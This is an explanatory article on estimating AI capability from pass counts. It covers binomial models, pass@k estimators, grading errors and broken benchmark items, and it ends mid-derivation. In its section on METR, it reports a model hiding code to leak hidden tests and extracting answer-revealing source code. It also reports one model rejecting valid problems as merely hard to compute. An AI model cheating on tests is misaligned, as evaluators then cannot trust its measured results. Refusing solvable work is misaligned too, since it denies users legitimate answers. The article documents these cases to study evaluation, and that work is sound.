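# Inferring AI capability from pass counts when items differ in difficulty and models get different numbers of attempts

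## What a pass count shows about a model

In an AI evaluation, researchers run a model on a set of tasks and mark each result. For many tasks the mark is pass or fail, depending on whether a program passes its tests, for example, or whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same model can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next, and evaluators often run every task several times. This produces a table of pass counts, such as 3 successes in 10 runs on one task and 0 in 10 on another. Inferring capability from pass counts means using such a table to judge how good the model is, whether it is better than another model, or whether it can do a particular thing at all.

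Inferring capability from a pass count is hard because different causes can produce the same count. A model may fail a task because it lacks the skill, because the task is too hard for nearly every model, because the prompt was poor, or because the evaluator stopped after too few runs. The methods for distinguishing these causes come from both AI research and older fields with the same problem, notably psychometrics (the statistics of educational and psychological testing) and ecology.

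### Items, attempts and conditions

An item is one task or question in an evaluation. An attempt is one independent run of a model on an item under fixed settings, and the pass count c is the number of successful attempts out of n on that item. The count depends on the success probability p, the chance that a single attempt passes.

That chance depends on the elicitation condition, which is the full setup under which the model works. It consists of the prompt, the tools, the scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools and act over many steps), the budget, and decoding settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies in ten jurisdictions, warns that weak elicitation can hide a model's abilities and that evaluators can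 overfit their prompts to the test.

Sampling effort means the number of attempts on an item together with the tokens (word fragments) or time that each attempt may use, so ten long attempts take more effort than ten short ones. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026), a study of reasoning models under token limits, counts only correct answers produced within a given budget, and predicts the chance of at least one success as both the budget and the number of samples vary.

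A model's ability and an item's difficulty are positions on one shared scale. Ability is estimated from the model's results on many items. The higher an item's difficulty, the lower every model's probability of success on it. Difficulty is also estimated from results, and human judgement can be a bad guide to it. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) analysed 22 language models for the US standards institute NIST. According to *New Report*, NIST's overview of the work, the difficulty they estimated from the models' answers on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, was only weakly related to the labels the question writers had assigned.

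### The binomial model of attempts

Nearly every method for pass counts starts from the same model. For model i on item j under elicitation condition e, with n attempts,

c ~ Binomial(n, p), where p = p(i, j, e).

The chance of exactly c passes is C(n, c) · p^c · (1 − p)^(n − c), where C(n, c) is the number of ways to choose which c attempts pass. The expected number of passes is np. The obvious estimate of p is c/n, and its standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. With 3 passes in 10, the estimate is 0.30 and the standard error is about 0.14, so ten attempts at a single item give only a rough estimate of p.

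The formula assumes that every attempt has the same p and that the outcome of one attempt does not affect another. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, call this the usual premise of count-based evaluation. They stress that p is "operational", meaning that changing the length cap, the rule for extracting the answer or the scorer changes the quantity being measured. Attempts are not independent if an agent finds files left over from its previous attempt, and they may not share the same p if they are run at different settings. In *EHR-RobustGym* (2026), a benchmark of clinical reasoning, most models were run four times per question, twice at temperature 0 and twice at 0.6, and the paper notes that the pooled results do not estimate probabilities at any fixed temperature. If p were 0.1 at one setting and 0.5 at the other, the pooled rate would tend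 to 0.3, which is not the value of p at either setting.

Repeated runs are still needed at temperature 0. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science points out that outputs still vary because of factors such as how a provider batches requests.

Statisticians usually write the log-odds of success, log(p/(1 − p)), as a sum of effects for the model, the item and the condition. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, does this with attempts grouped within items and items within subject areas, so that estimates based on few results can also draw on the rest of the data. Whether such a sum fits real models has to be checked against data. The binomial model itself does not restrict how p varies from item to item, which causes most of the difficulty in comparing models.

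### Two models with unequal numbers of attempts

Suppose model A gets one attempt at each of 20 items and passes 8. Model B gets ten attempts at each of the same items and passes 12 at least once. A leaderboard that counts items solved would rank B above A, 12 to 8.

Now suppose B has a 0.09 probability of passing each item on each attempt. The probability that all ten attempts at an item fail is 0.91^10, or about 0.39, so B passes an item at least once with probability 0.61. Its expected score over 20 items is 12.2, which is about what B got. B could therefore have got its score by passing about 9% of its attempts, while A passed 40%.

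B may not be the weaker model. It might pass 12 items every time and the other 8 never, which would give it an average success probability of 0.60, well above A's. If B's expected score is 12, its average success probability can be anywhere from 0.088, when all items have the same p, to 0.60. A's result likewise doesn't determine how many items it would solve with ten attempts at each. A model with an average of 0.40 could expect to solve 8 items if it always passes those and never the others, or 19.9 if its probability is 0.4 on every item.

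The full pass counts would settle much of this. The table lists how many items B should have at each count in the two extreme cases.

| Passes in ten attempts | p = 0.09 on all 20 items | p = 1 on 12 items, 0 on 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8 | 8 |
| 1 | 7.7 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 0 |
| 3 to 9 | 1.1 | 0 |
| 10 | almost 0 | 12 |
| Expected passes in all 200 attempts | 18 | 120 |

An evaluator who records only "solved at least once" loses the difference between 18 successes and 120. With the counts, the evaluator can compare the models by their average success probability on a single attempt (pass@1) or, allowing each model k attempts, by the chance that at least one passes, averaged over items (pass@k). Pass@k has a standard estimator when k is no larger than n, the number of attempts made per item. Model A made only one attempt per item, so the models can be compared only at k = 1.

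Giving models the same number of attempts does not always settle which one is best, though. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents on banking work, gave each of three models eight attempts at 25 tasks.

| Model | Tasks passed at least once | Tasks passed all eight times | Estimated chance that two attempts both pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 20 | 1 | 16.4% |
| Gemini | 19 | 0 | 24.4% |
| Opus | 17 | 6 | 32.7% |

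Of the three models, Grok solves the most tasks at least once and Opus the fewest, but Opus is the best at solving a task twice in a row and Grok is the worst. With only 25 tasks, the gap between 20 and 17 solved is weak evidence, but the reversal follows from how each model's successes are spread over the tasks, which no single number can show. The choice of scoring rule can change the result a lot. For one model in *EHR-RobustGym*, the same four runs give a score of 20.5% if any pass counts and 5.2% if all four must pass.

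### Three questions put to the same count

The most modest use of a pass count is to estimate how often a model succeeds under the protocol used. For the items tested, this requires only the two assumptions of the binomial model and correct scoring. But the average can hide how success varies within and between questions. NIST's overview describes two sets of reasoning puzzles on which a group of models scored about 83%. On the formal logic puzzles, results varied more between attempts at the same question, and less between questions, than on the puzzles about simple tables.

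Evaluators often want to draw conclusions about similar tasks too, which requires assuming that the items are something like a random sample of those tasks. Keller and colleagues call performance on the fixed set "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider population "generalized accuracy". The two need different error bars. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) gives an example in which half the items have p = 1 and half have p = 0. Every rerun on those items gives exactly 50%, so the benchmark score has no sampling error. A fresh draw of 20 items from the same population would still move the score by about 11 percentage points either way. In NIST's data, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

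Two models' average scores can be compared directly if both attempted the same items with the same effort. Otherwise, the evaluator has to put the models on a common scale, which requires assuming that items keep roughly the same order of difficulty from one model to another. Item response models, which estimate ability and difficulty together, rely on this assumption. There is some evidence that it holds less well than it used to. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) reports that a single underlying dimension accounted for 92% of the variance across four benchmarks in 2023–2024, and for 64% after models that reason at length before answering arrived. Four benchmarks is a small sample, and 64% is still a large share, but a single ranking of models now loses more information than it did.

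Evaluators comparing models also have to decide whether to give them all the same prompt. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises scoring all models by the same rules, but allows prompts to differ when the aim is to find what each model is capable of, since a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly. An evaluator who varies the prompts assumes that elicitation was about equally good for each model, which is hard to check.

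**Can the model do the task at all?** One genuine pass proves that p is above zero under that condition, but no run of failures proves that p is zero: if p is 0.01, ten attempts all fail about 90% of the time. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) gives the rule of thumb that with n samples, a pass rate below 1/n will probably look like zero, so its experiments used at least 16,384 samples per problem. Ye shows that counts support only a lower bound on the share of problems that a model can ever solve. Ecologists face the same problem when a species that nobody saw on a visit may still live at the site, and they use occupancy models to separate absence from missed detection.

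A genuine pass is also weaker evidence than it sounds. On a multiple-choice item with four options, blind guessing passes at least once in ten attempts 94% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) deals with lucky guesses by setting two thresholds on the success probability. The task counts as practically impossible for the model below the lower threshold and reliably solved above the upper one, with an intermediate zone between them. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), the philosophers Harding and Sharadin similarly propose that a model can do something, roughly, when it would reliably succeed at it if it "tried". *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of reasoning models, instead uses pass@k as its measure of "overall problem-solving capability". A model like B, with p = 0.09, looks fairly capable by that measure at k = 10, but it probably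 lacks the capability under Harding and Sharadin's definition, unless it would succeed reliably under a better condition.

*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which need training. Failures under one prompt are consistent with either. Anyone who reads zero passes as "cannot" is therefore assuming that enough effort went into testing and that no reasonable change of conditions would have helped. An isolated failure is even weaker evidence because, as *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) notes, it may come from an unlucky generation, an ambiguous question or an error in reading the answer.

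### Jo and Wilson on scores as inferences

Jo and Wilson (2026) make a more general argument about these added assumptions in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning. They argue that a benchmark score is only ever indirect evidence of capability, and that anyone who reads it as such already relies on some theory of what being capable means. They contrast broad tests of "reasoning" with a program that detects a rare disease. Everyone agrees that the program should catch the disease without raising false alarms, and suitable metrics follow from that purpose. There is no such agreement about a reasoning test, where one question may call on memory, language and several kinds of inference.

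Jo and Wilson argue that evaluators who report average accuracy as capability have chosen classical test theory, usually without saying so. This theory, which dates from the early twentieth century, treats an observed score as a true score plus an error that averages zero and is uncorrelated with the true score. One alternative is item response theory, under which two AI models with equal accuracy can have unequal ability. Another is cognitive diagnostic modeling, which lists separate skills and the items that need them, and allows for slips by an AI model that has the skills and lucky guesses by one that lacks them.

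All these theories grew up around human test-takers and treat leftover error as noise. Jo and Wilson argue that AI systems violate this systematically, because phrasing, decoding settings and context push results in a consistent direction. They write the score on an item as

score = true score + shift from phrasing + shift from settings + shift from context + noise.

More attempts reduce only the sampling error. If an unlucky phrasing lowers a model's success probability from 0.6 to 0.4, a thousand attempts will give a precise estimate of 0.4. Most benchmarks contain only one phrasing of each question, and often the same people wrote them all, so evaluators cannot separate the shift from the true score using the data. Several phrasings per question help if the shifts average out across them, which is again an assumption.

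Jo and Wilson tried four theories on seven open-source models and eight tasks with varied phrasings. Accuracy and estimated ability mostly ranked the models alike, so the choice of theory may matter little to an evaluator who only wants to rank models. But one Qwen model had the same accuracy on two tasks and a higher estimated ability on the one with harder questions. Two skill-based theories also gave different estimates of several models' social reasoning, because one of them included an extra skill, world knowledge, that could account for the failures. The experiment has no independent measure of ability, so it shows that the theories give different results but not which is more accurate.

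Jo and Wilson take up two objections. Some researchers regard benchmarks as engineering tools, useful as long as they track progress quickly and cheaply. Jo and Wilson reply that these researchers still decide which variation to ignore, and that writing the decision down would barely slow them down. Others care only whether scores predict results in real use. Jo and Wilson agree that prediction is the final test, but argue that a clear account of the score helps show what it is predicting. This is persuasive for anyone who uses a score outside its original setting. It has less force for a team comparing two versions of one model on a fixed set of items, because that team is asking only the first of the three questions.

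*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), which applies the psychometric theory of validity to machine learning, requires stronger support for claims about underlying capabilities: a theory that explains the capability and its relation to others, and data that sample the behaviour the theory connects with it. Jo and Wilson ask only for an "Evaluation Card" on which evaluators state what a higher score means, what structure they assume in the tasks, which factors they varied or held fixed, and whether other theories would change the result. For models A and B, the entry on fixed factors would have been "one attempt" and "ten attempts".

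## Deciding what counts as an attempt, a pass and an item

To interpret the results of model B's ten attempts, readers also need to know how long each attempt could run, whether a crash counted as a failure, whether the model could see its earlier tries, and how the grader decided that an answer was right. Nobody can recover these facts from the counts, so evaluators need to settle them before the first run. They should record both n and c for every model and item, including items with no passes, along with the token and time limits, the tools, the grader version and the stopping rule.

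### Where an attempt ends

A model that solves most problems under one token limit can solve none under a lower one. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) gave two small open models four fresh attempts at mathematics problems under each of four limits. As the limit rose from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens, the share of problems that Ministral-3 solved rose from 0% to 79%, while Gemma-4's share stayed at 10–12%. Each figure covers about 40 problems. Problems that a model solved almost at once were left out of its set, so the two sets differ and the figures can't be used to rank the models. But they show that the limit caused most of Ministral-3's failures at 1,024 tokens, and that Gemma-4's failures had some other cause, at least up to 8,192.

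For agents that write and run programs, available memory also affects the success rate. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports results for one Claude model on the same Terminal-Bench 2.0 coding tasks under six resource settings. The strictest setting killed any run that exceeded the recommended memory, and the loosest had no cap. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher without a cap. Up to three times the recommended resources, the increase mostly prevented crashes, and scores changed no more than chance would explain. Beyond that, the success rate rose by almost 4 points while the crash rate fell by only 1.6, because the looser settings made the tasks easier by letting the agent use approaches that need a lot of memory.

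An evaluator also needs a rule for crashes. If 100 attempts produce 50 passes and 6 crashes, the pass rate is 50% when crashes count as failures and 53% when the evaluator drops them. Dropping crashes is fair only if they are unrelated to how the attempt was going. In Anthropic's data, most of the tasks that crashed under the strictest setting would have failed anyway, so dropping them would have inflated the model's pass rate.

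The stopping rule also affects the estimate. Suppose an evaluator reruns an item until it passes, and the true success probability is 0.1. Then c is always 1, n varies, and c/n averages 0.26 over many such items, because the few that pass on the first attempt count as 100%. Dividing total passes by total attempts avoids most of this bias, since 20 such items would take about 200 attempts to give 20 passes. The evaluator can make this correction only if they recorded the number of attempts, not just that each item passed.

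Adding attempts where the first results look unclear has a similar effect. Bulut took 148 partly finished solutions, each with one to three successes in four continuations, and ran four more continuations from each. Since he had selected the cases using the first four results, he also checked the second four alone. In 58% of cases, one to three of these succeeded again, so the middling success rates were not just a product of the selection.

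### Attempts that share information

A cache that returns a stored answer violates the binomial model's assumption that attempts are independent. If the probability of a pass, p, is 0.3 and the system repeats its first answer ten times, the chance of at least one pass is still 0.3, whereas ten independent attempts would give 0.97. Ten passes out of ten on an easy item are consistent with independence, since p may be close to 1.

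Weaker links between attempts also cost information. If any two attempts at an item have correlation ρ, the variance of the pass count is

np(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

With ten attempts and a correlation of ρ = 0.1 between them, the variance of the pass count is 1.9 times the binomial value, so the ten attempts give about as much information as five independent ones. Attempts may be correlated because they share a memory file, or because a slow hour on the provider's servers makes several of them time out together. Anthropic has noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, though it has not measured the effect, and it advises running evaluations at several times and on several days. Differences in success probability, which beta-binomial models describe, can also make pass counts vary more than the binomial model predicts, so extra variation alone does not prove that attempts influenced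 each other.

Retries after feedback are a common case of dependence. Suppose a coding agent submits a program, sees which tests failed and tries again. Let p₁ be its chance of passing on the first submission, and p₂, p₃ and so on its chance on each later one, given that all the earlier ones failed. The chance of passing within k submissions is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ).

If p₁ is 0.2 and feedback raises the chance of success to 0.5 on each of the next two submissions, the agent passes within three submissions 80% of the time. Three independent attempts at p = 0.2 would succeed 49% of the time. Treating the 80% as pass@3 on a single item would therefore give an estimated success probability of 0.42 per attempt, about twice p₁. Feedback can also hurt if it keeps the model working on a bad idea that a fresh start would have avoided.

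In nine comparisons, Bulut tested continuing Ministral-3's unfinished work against starting again with the same total number of tokens. Continuing did better in all nine, with a median advantage of 31 percentage points. He had picked cases where the unfinished work already led to success most of the time, so the result doesn't show that continuing always helps, but it does show that a try that builds on earlier work can have a very different p from a fresh one. The simplest remedy is to treat the whole sequence of submissions as one attempt, and to record the number of submissions and the feedback as part of the elicitation condition.

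### Grading errors over many attempts

Let f be the chance that the grader passes a wrong answer and m the chance that it fails a right one. The pass rate that the evaluator sees on one attempt is then

p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f.

For a model that cannot solve the item, p is 0 and this equals f. If f = 1%, its pass@1 is wrong by at most one percentage point. But if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false pass in k attempts is 1 − (1 − f)^k, which grows quickly with k.

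| Attempts | At least one false pass, f = 1% | At least one false pass, f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |

At f = 1%, a model that can solve none of 20 items would appear to solve about 13 of them with 100 attempts at each. The false-pass rate grows more slowly with k if the errors are concentrated in a few items. If 1% of items accept any answer and the rest have perfect graders, the rate averages 1% at every k. To correct pass@100, the evaluator therefore has to know how the errors are spread over items as well as the overall error rate.

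If the grader passes 1% of wrong answers (f = 1%), a model that gives 100 wrong answers will get one pass on average, so someone should read the passing output before calling the item solved. Evaluators can also run known wrong answers through the grader. If 300 independent wrong answers all fail, f is probably below 1%, provided they resemble the wrong answers that models give. Some occupancy models in ecology also allow for false detections.

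A scoring rule that ignores a model's reasons for its answer can also produce false passes. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, gave 14 models pairs of mechanics problems, one valid and one made impossible by changing a given value or assumption. On the impossible version, a reply of "cannot solve" counted as correct. One model, gpt-oss-120b, rejected 10 of the 30 impossible problems. It also rejected 14 of the valid ones, and every time the only reason it gave was that the calculation was hard to do by hand.

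Under the same rule, other models failed even though they had understood the problem. Three recent models gave 12 replies that did not reject an impossible problem, but in 11 of them the model pointed out the flaw, answered a corrected version and reported "solved". Whether these replies are failures depends on what the evaluator wants to know. They would mislead software that reads only the status, but a score based on the status gives little evidence of whether the model can spot the flaw. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a similar case, in which Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected one.

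### How METR scored cheating

The definition of a pass can matter more than the number of attempts. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time (METR, 2026). METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer.

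| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR's standard practice is to count cheating as failure. This makes sense if the question is how often the model does the task as set, but it may understate what the model could do, since a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding attempts that involved cheating assumes that the model would have done about as well on them as on the rest, which is wrong if it cheats mainly when it is stuck. Discarding them also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

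METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far beyond its competitors. It also believes that prompts and the wording of tasks can affect how often models cheat. If so, the cheating rate partly reflects how the model was elicited.

Evaluators can at least record cheating separately, so that readers can choose how to count it. If ten attempts at an item give 2 honest passes, 5 cheats and 3 ordinary failures, the pass rate is 20% with cheats counted as failures, 70% with cheats counted as passes and 40% with cheats excluded. A reader who sees only c = 2 and n = 10 cannot calculate the other two rates.

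### Broken items

An item can also be impossible to pass honestly. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. In each one, a model has to fix a reported issue, and its code has to pass tests it cannot see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found that 59.4% of the 138 had flaws in the tests or description that made the problem extremely difficult or impossible, even for the most capable model or human.

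In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details of one particular solution. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem never mentioned, and this made many valid solutions fail immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One problem described a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that fixed three bugs. A further 5.1% had other faults.

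OpenAI chose these problems because a model had trouble with them, so the 59.4% error rate applies only to this subset. The 82 faulty problems make up 16% of the benchmark's 500. If all 82 were truly impossible, a model could score at most 83.6% without cheating, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Much of the apparent room for improvement may therefore have come from bad tests. More attempts would not have revealed this, because p stays near zero on a broken item however able the model is.

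Some models passed broken items anyway. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one case, the tests required a parameter that the description did not ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. A pass on a broken item may therefore mean that the model saw the answer in training. An audit that looks only at failures will also miss tests that wrongly accept bad solutions.

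OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but according to the website NeuronFeed, OpenAI later found serious faults in about 30% of that benchmark's 731 public tasks.

### When no model passes an item

Anthropic advises that if a frontier model never passes a task in 100 attempts, the task is most often broken. This rule of thumb comes from engineering practice and is meant for teams that write their own tests. Anthropic gives no figures for it, and it would be a poor guide to a benchmark designed to be beyond current models.

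Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *X-Coder*, relied on a similar assumption when they built programming tasks for training. They removed about 36.9% of their tasks because GPT-5 had a zero pass rate on them. Some of those tasks may have been very hard rather than faulty. Losing hard tasks matters little for training data, but an evaluator who did the same would delete the items that show the limit of a model's ability. The filter also missed some faulty tasks. In a human audit of 150 of the training tasks, 90.0% were well defined and 87.3% had a correct reference solution.

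Before accepting zero passes as evidence of inability, an evaluator can make several checks:

1. Run a reference solution through the same grader under the same limits. If it fails, the item or the setup is broken.
2. Compare the description with the grader. Anthropic mentions tasks in Terminal-Bench whose tests expected a file at a location that the instructions never gave.
3. Ask two experts to judge some answers independently. If they disagree about what should pass, the item is ambiguous.
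4. Read the failed attempts, looking for correct work that the grader rejected and for runs that hit a limit.
5. Raise the token, time and memory limits and run the item again.

For numerical problems, a second solution method can replace the experts. Yang and Wang solved each of their problems in two independent ways and required the answers to agree to one part in a million. If an item is broken, the evaluator should remove it for every model, including any that passed it. An item that passes all five checks may still be too hard for every model tested, and its zeros should stay in the data.

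### The number of attempts in an "any correct" label

Researchers often turn pass counts into labels such as "can solve" and "cannot solve". Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) needed such labels in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* to train models to decide, before answering, whether to attempt a question or hand it to a stronger system. They labelled a mathematics question solvable if at least one of five attempts was correct. They point out that changing the number of attempts, k, changes what the label means, as a calculation for independent attempts shows.

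| k | Chance of "can solve" at p = 0.05 | Chance of "can solve" at p = 0.2 | p at which the label is a coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% | 0.50 |
| 5 | 23% | 67% | 0.13 |
| 20 | 64% | 99% | 0.034 |
| 100 | 99% | almost 100% | 0.007 |

"Can solve" means roughly that p is above 0.13 with five attempts and above 0.007 with 100. Extra attempts normally make an estimate more precise, but here they also lower the threshold, and in the limit any p above zero counts as "can solve". Under a majority rule the threshold stays at 0.5, so as k grows, the label converges to "can solve" if p is above 0.5 and to "cannot solve" if it is below.

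Yang and colleagues used a majority rule for science questions, which were multiple choice with about ten options. A model that guesses blindly among ten options gets at least one of five attempts right 41% of the time, but at least three right less than 1% of the time. The majority rule also excludes real but unreliable ability, since a model with a 20% chance of answering correctly on each attempt meets it only 6% of the time.

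The trained models predicted their labels about equally well when the researchers varied k and the number of correct answers required on the mathematics questions. Scores for different values of k ranged from 0.78 to 0.82, where 1 is perfect. This suggests that the training method works for several definitions of "can solve". The definitions are still not interchangeable, because a question with p = 0.05 would probably change its label between k = 5 and k = 20.

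## Estimating and forecasting pass@k for one model

An evaluator who labels an item "can solve" when at least one of five attempts passes is crudely measuring pass@5. If attempts are independent, pass@k is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k over items, where p is the model's chance of passing an item on a single attempt. Evaluators don't observe p, only c passes in n attempts. If n is at least k, a simple estimator gives the right answer on average. If k is larger than n, the evaluator has to forecast pass@k, and the forecast depends on an assumption about how p varies between items.

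### Estimating pass@k when n is at least k

The most direct method is to make exactly k attempts at each item and report the share of items with a pass. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, OpenAI's paper on its Codex programming models, point out that this estimate can have high variance. They instead made 200 attempts at each of 164 Python problems and estimated pass@k, for k up to 100, by averaging this quantity over the problems:

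1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k).

C(n, k) is the number of possible groups of k attempts from the n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of those groups that contain only failures. The estimate is therefore the share of groups with at least one pass. With 2 passes in 10 attempts and k = 5, 56 of the 252 possible groups contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252 = 0.778. If there are fewer than k failures, every group contains a pass and the estimate is 1.

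The estimator is unbiased because any group of k attempts chosen before the run has probability (1 − p)^k of containing only failures. The expected share of all-failure groups is therefore also (1 − p)^k, even though the groups overlap. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) uses the same idea to derive the estimator's full distribution, by tracking one selected group alongside the total count.

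Using every group also reduces the noise. If p is 0.2, scoring five attempts as "any pass" gives 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of 0.47. Applying the formula to ten attempts lowers the standard deviation to 0.29, compared with 0.33 from averaging two separate sets of five.

For n = 200, the numbers of groups are too large for ordinary computer arithmetic, so Chen and colleagues calculate the ratio as the product of (1 − k/i) for every i from n − c + 1 to n. In the example, this is (1 − 5/9)(1 − 5/10) = 0.222, and subtracting it from 1 gives 0.778 again.

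Plugging the observed pass rate into the formula for a single item, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, gives an estimate of pass@k that is too low on average, by an amount that depends on n. With 2 passes in 10 attempts and k = 5, the estimate is 0.672, which is exactly right if the true pass rate p is 0.2. But c varies from run to run, and the errors do not cancel, because a low count lowers the estimate more than an equally distant high count raises it. If p is 0.2, the estimate drops from 0.67 to 0 when the model passes no attempts, but rises only to 0.92 when it passes four.

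| Attempts per item (p = 0.2) | Average plug-in estimate of pass@5 | Average unbiased estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 0.66 | 0.67 |

For the same model, a laboratory that made 50 attempts per item would report a higher pass@5 than one that made 5. Chen and colleagues found that the gap doesn't fully close even when n is more than five times k. The unbiased estimator removes the gap only on average. In the example, it gives 0.778 when the true value might well be 0.672, and lower estimates at other counts offset the difference.

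No unbiased estimator of pass@k exists when k is greater than n. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025), a paper on training models for pass@k, derives this from a theorem of Kolmogorov. The expected value of any statistic calculated from n attempts is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, while 1 − (1 − p)^k has degree k, so the two can be equal for every p only if n is at least k. Model A has only one attempt per item, so any estimate of its pass@2 must be biased for some values of p.

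An estimate of pass@k applies to one elicitation condition, and the best condition can change with k. For one Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because varied attempts are more likely to include a correct one. If a curve uses the best temperature at each k, an item's success probability p can change along the curve, so 1 − (1 − p)^k with a single p per item no longer describes it.

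A high pass@k is useful in practice only if something can identify the attempt that passed. A fine-tuned version of Codex solved 77.5% of the problems within 100 attempts when unit tests chose the answer, but only 44.5% when the attempt with the highest average log-probability was chosen. A high k can also obscure differences between models. Xiao, Su and colleagues (2025) found in *Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation* that pass@10 on 20 questions made Llama-4-Maverick look about equal to DeepSeek-R1, which none of their other measures did.

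### What zero passes in ten attempts allow

When c is 0, both the unbiased estimator and the plug-in give 0 for every k up to n. To find out how large p could still be, the evaluator can look for the value at which ten failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^10 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 0.26.

If a model fails all n attempts at an item, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its success probability per attempt, p, is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n once n reaches about 30. The bound is 0.030 after 100 failures and 0.0030 after 1,000.

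The bound looks much weaker when restated as pass@k. An item with p = 0.26 has a pass@5 of 0.78 and a pass@10 of 0.95. Ten failures on one item are therefore compatible with a model that would usually solve it within ten more attempts.

The 95% confidence level applies only to an item that the evaluator chose before seeing the results. Suppose that 20 items all have p = 0.3. There is a 44% chance that at least one of them has no passes in ten attempts, and an evaluator who picked out that item would wrongly conclude that its p was below 0.26. If all 20 items have no passes in ten attempts each, their average p is below 0.015 with 95% confidence, however p varies between them. This is because, for a given average, 200 straight failures are most likely when every item has the same p.

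A Bayesian evaluator starts with a prior distribution for p, which describes the plausible values before the run, and updates it with the pass count. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) notes that this easily gives error bars for pass@k on a single question. But the choice of prior matters a lot when passes are rare. A flat prior treats every p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. With that prior, after ten failures, the predicted chance of at least one pass in the next k attempts is k/(11 + k). This is 0.48 for k = 10 and 0.90 for k = 100, which is very optimistic for an item the model has never passed.

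*Don't Pass@k* (2025) applies the Bayesian approach to whole evaluations with a method called Bayes@N, which lets evaluators supply their own prior. It warns that someone could pick a prior to exaggerate a model's performance, and asks evaluators to document the prior and report credible intervals, the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals. Evaluators could instead estimate the prior from the results on all the items. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* notes that error bars for a single pass@k figure covering a whole dataset would need a hierarchical Bayesian model, which also pools results across questions.

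### The beta-binomial model

Forecasting pass@k requires the whole distribution of success probabilities across problems, especially its low end. Chen and colleagues show three problems on which one Codex model had success probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. After a hundred attempts at each, the third problem would still be unsolved 61% of the time, whereas all three would almost certainly be solved if each had the average probability of 0.36.

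The beta distribution is a convenient family of distributions for quantities between 0 and 1. Two positive numbers, a and b, set its shape. Its density is

p^(a − 1) · (1 − p)^(b − 1)/B(a, b),

where B(a, b), the beta function, is the constant that makes the total probability 1. The mean is a/(a + b). When a is below 1, many items have p close to 0, and when b is below 1, many have p close to 1.

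Multiplying the binomial chance of c passes, C(n, c) · p^c · (1 − p)^(n − c), by the beta density gives an expression in which p has the power a + c − 1 and 1 − p has the power b + n − c − 1. Integrating over p then gives the beta-binomial likelihood:

P(c passes in n) = C(n, c) · B(a + c, b + n − c)/B(a, b).

The evaluator multiplies these probabilities across all items and finds the a and b that maximize the product. Items can have different values of n, and items with no passes need no special treatment.

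The forecast comes from the same kind of integral. The average chance that k attempts all fail is the average of (1 − p)^k, which is B(a, b + k)/B(a, b). Therefore

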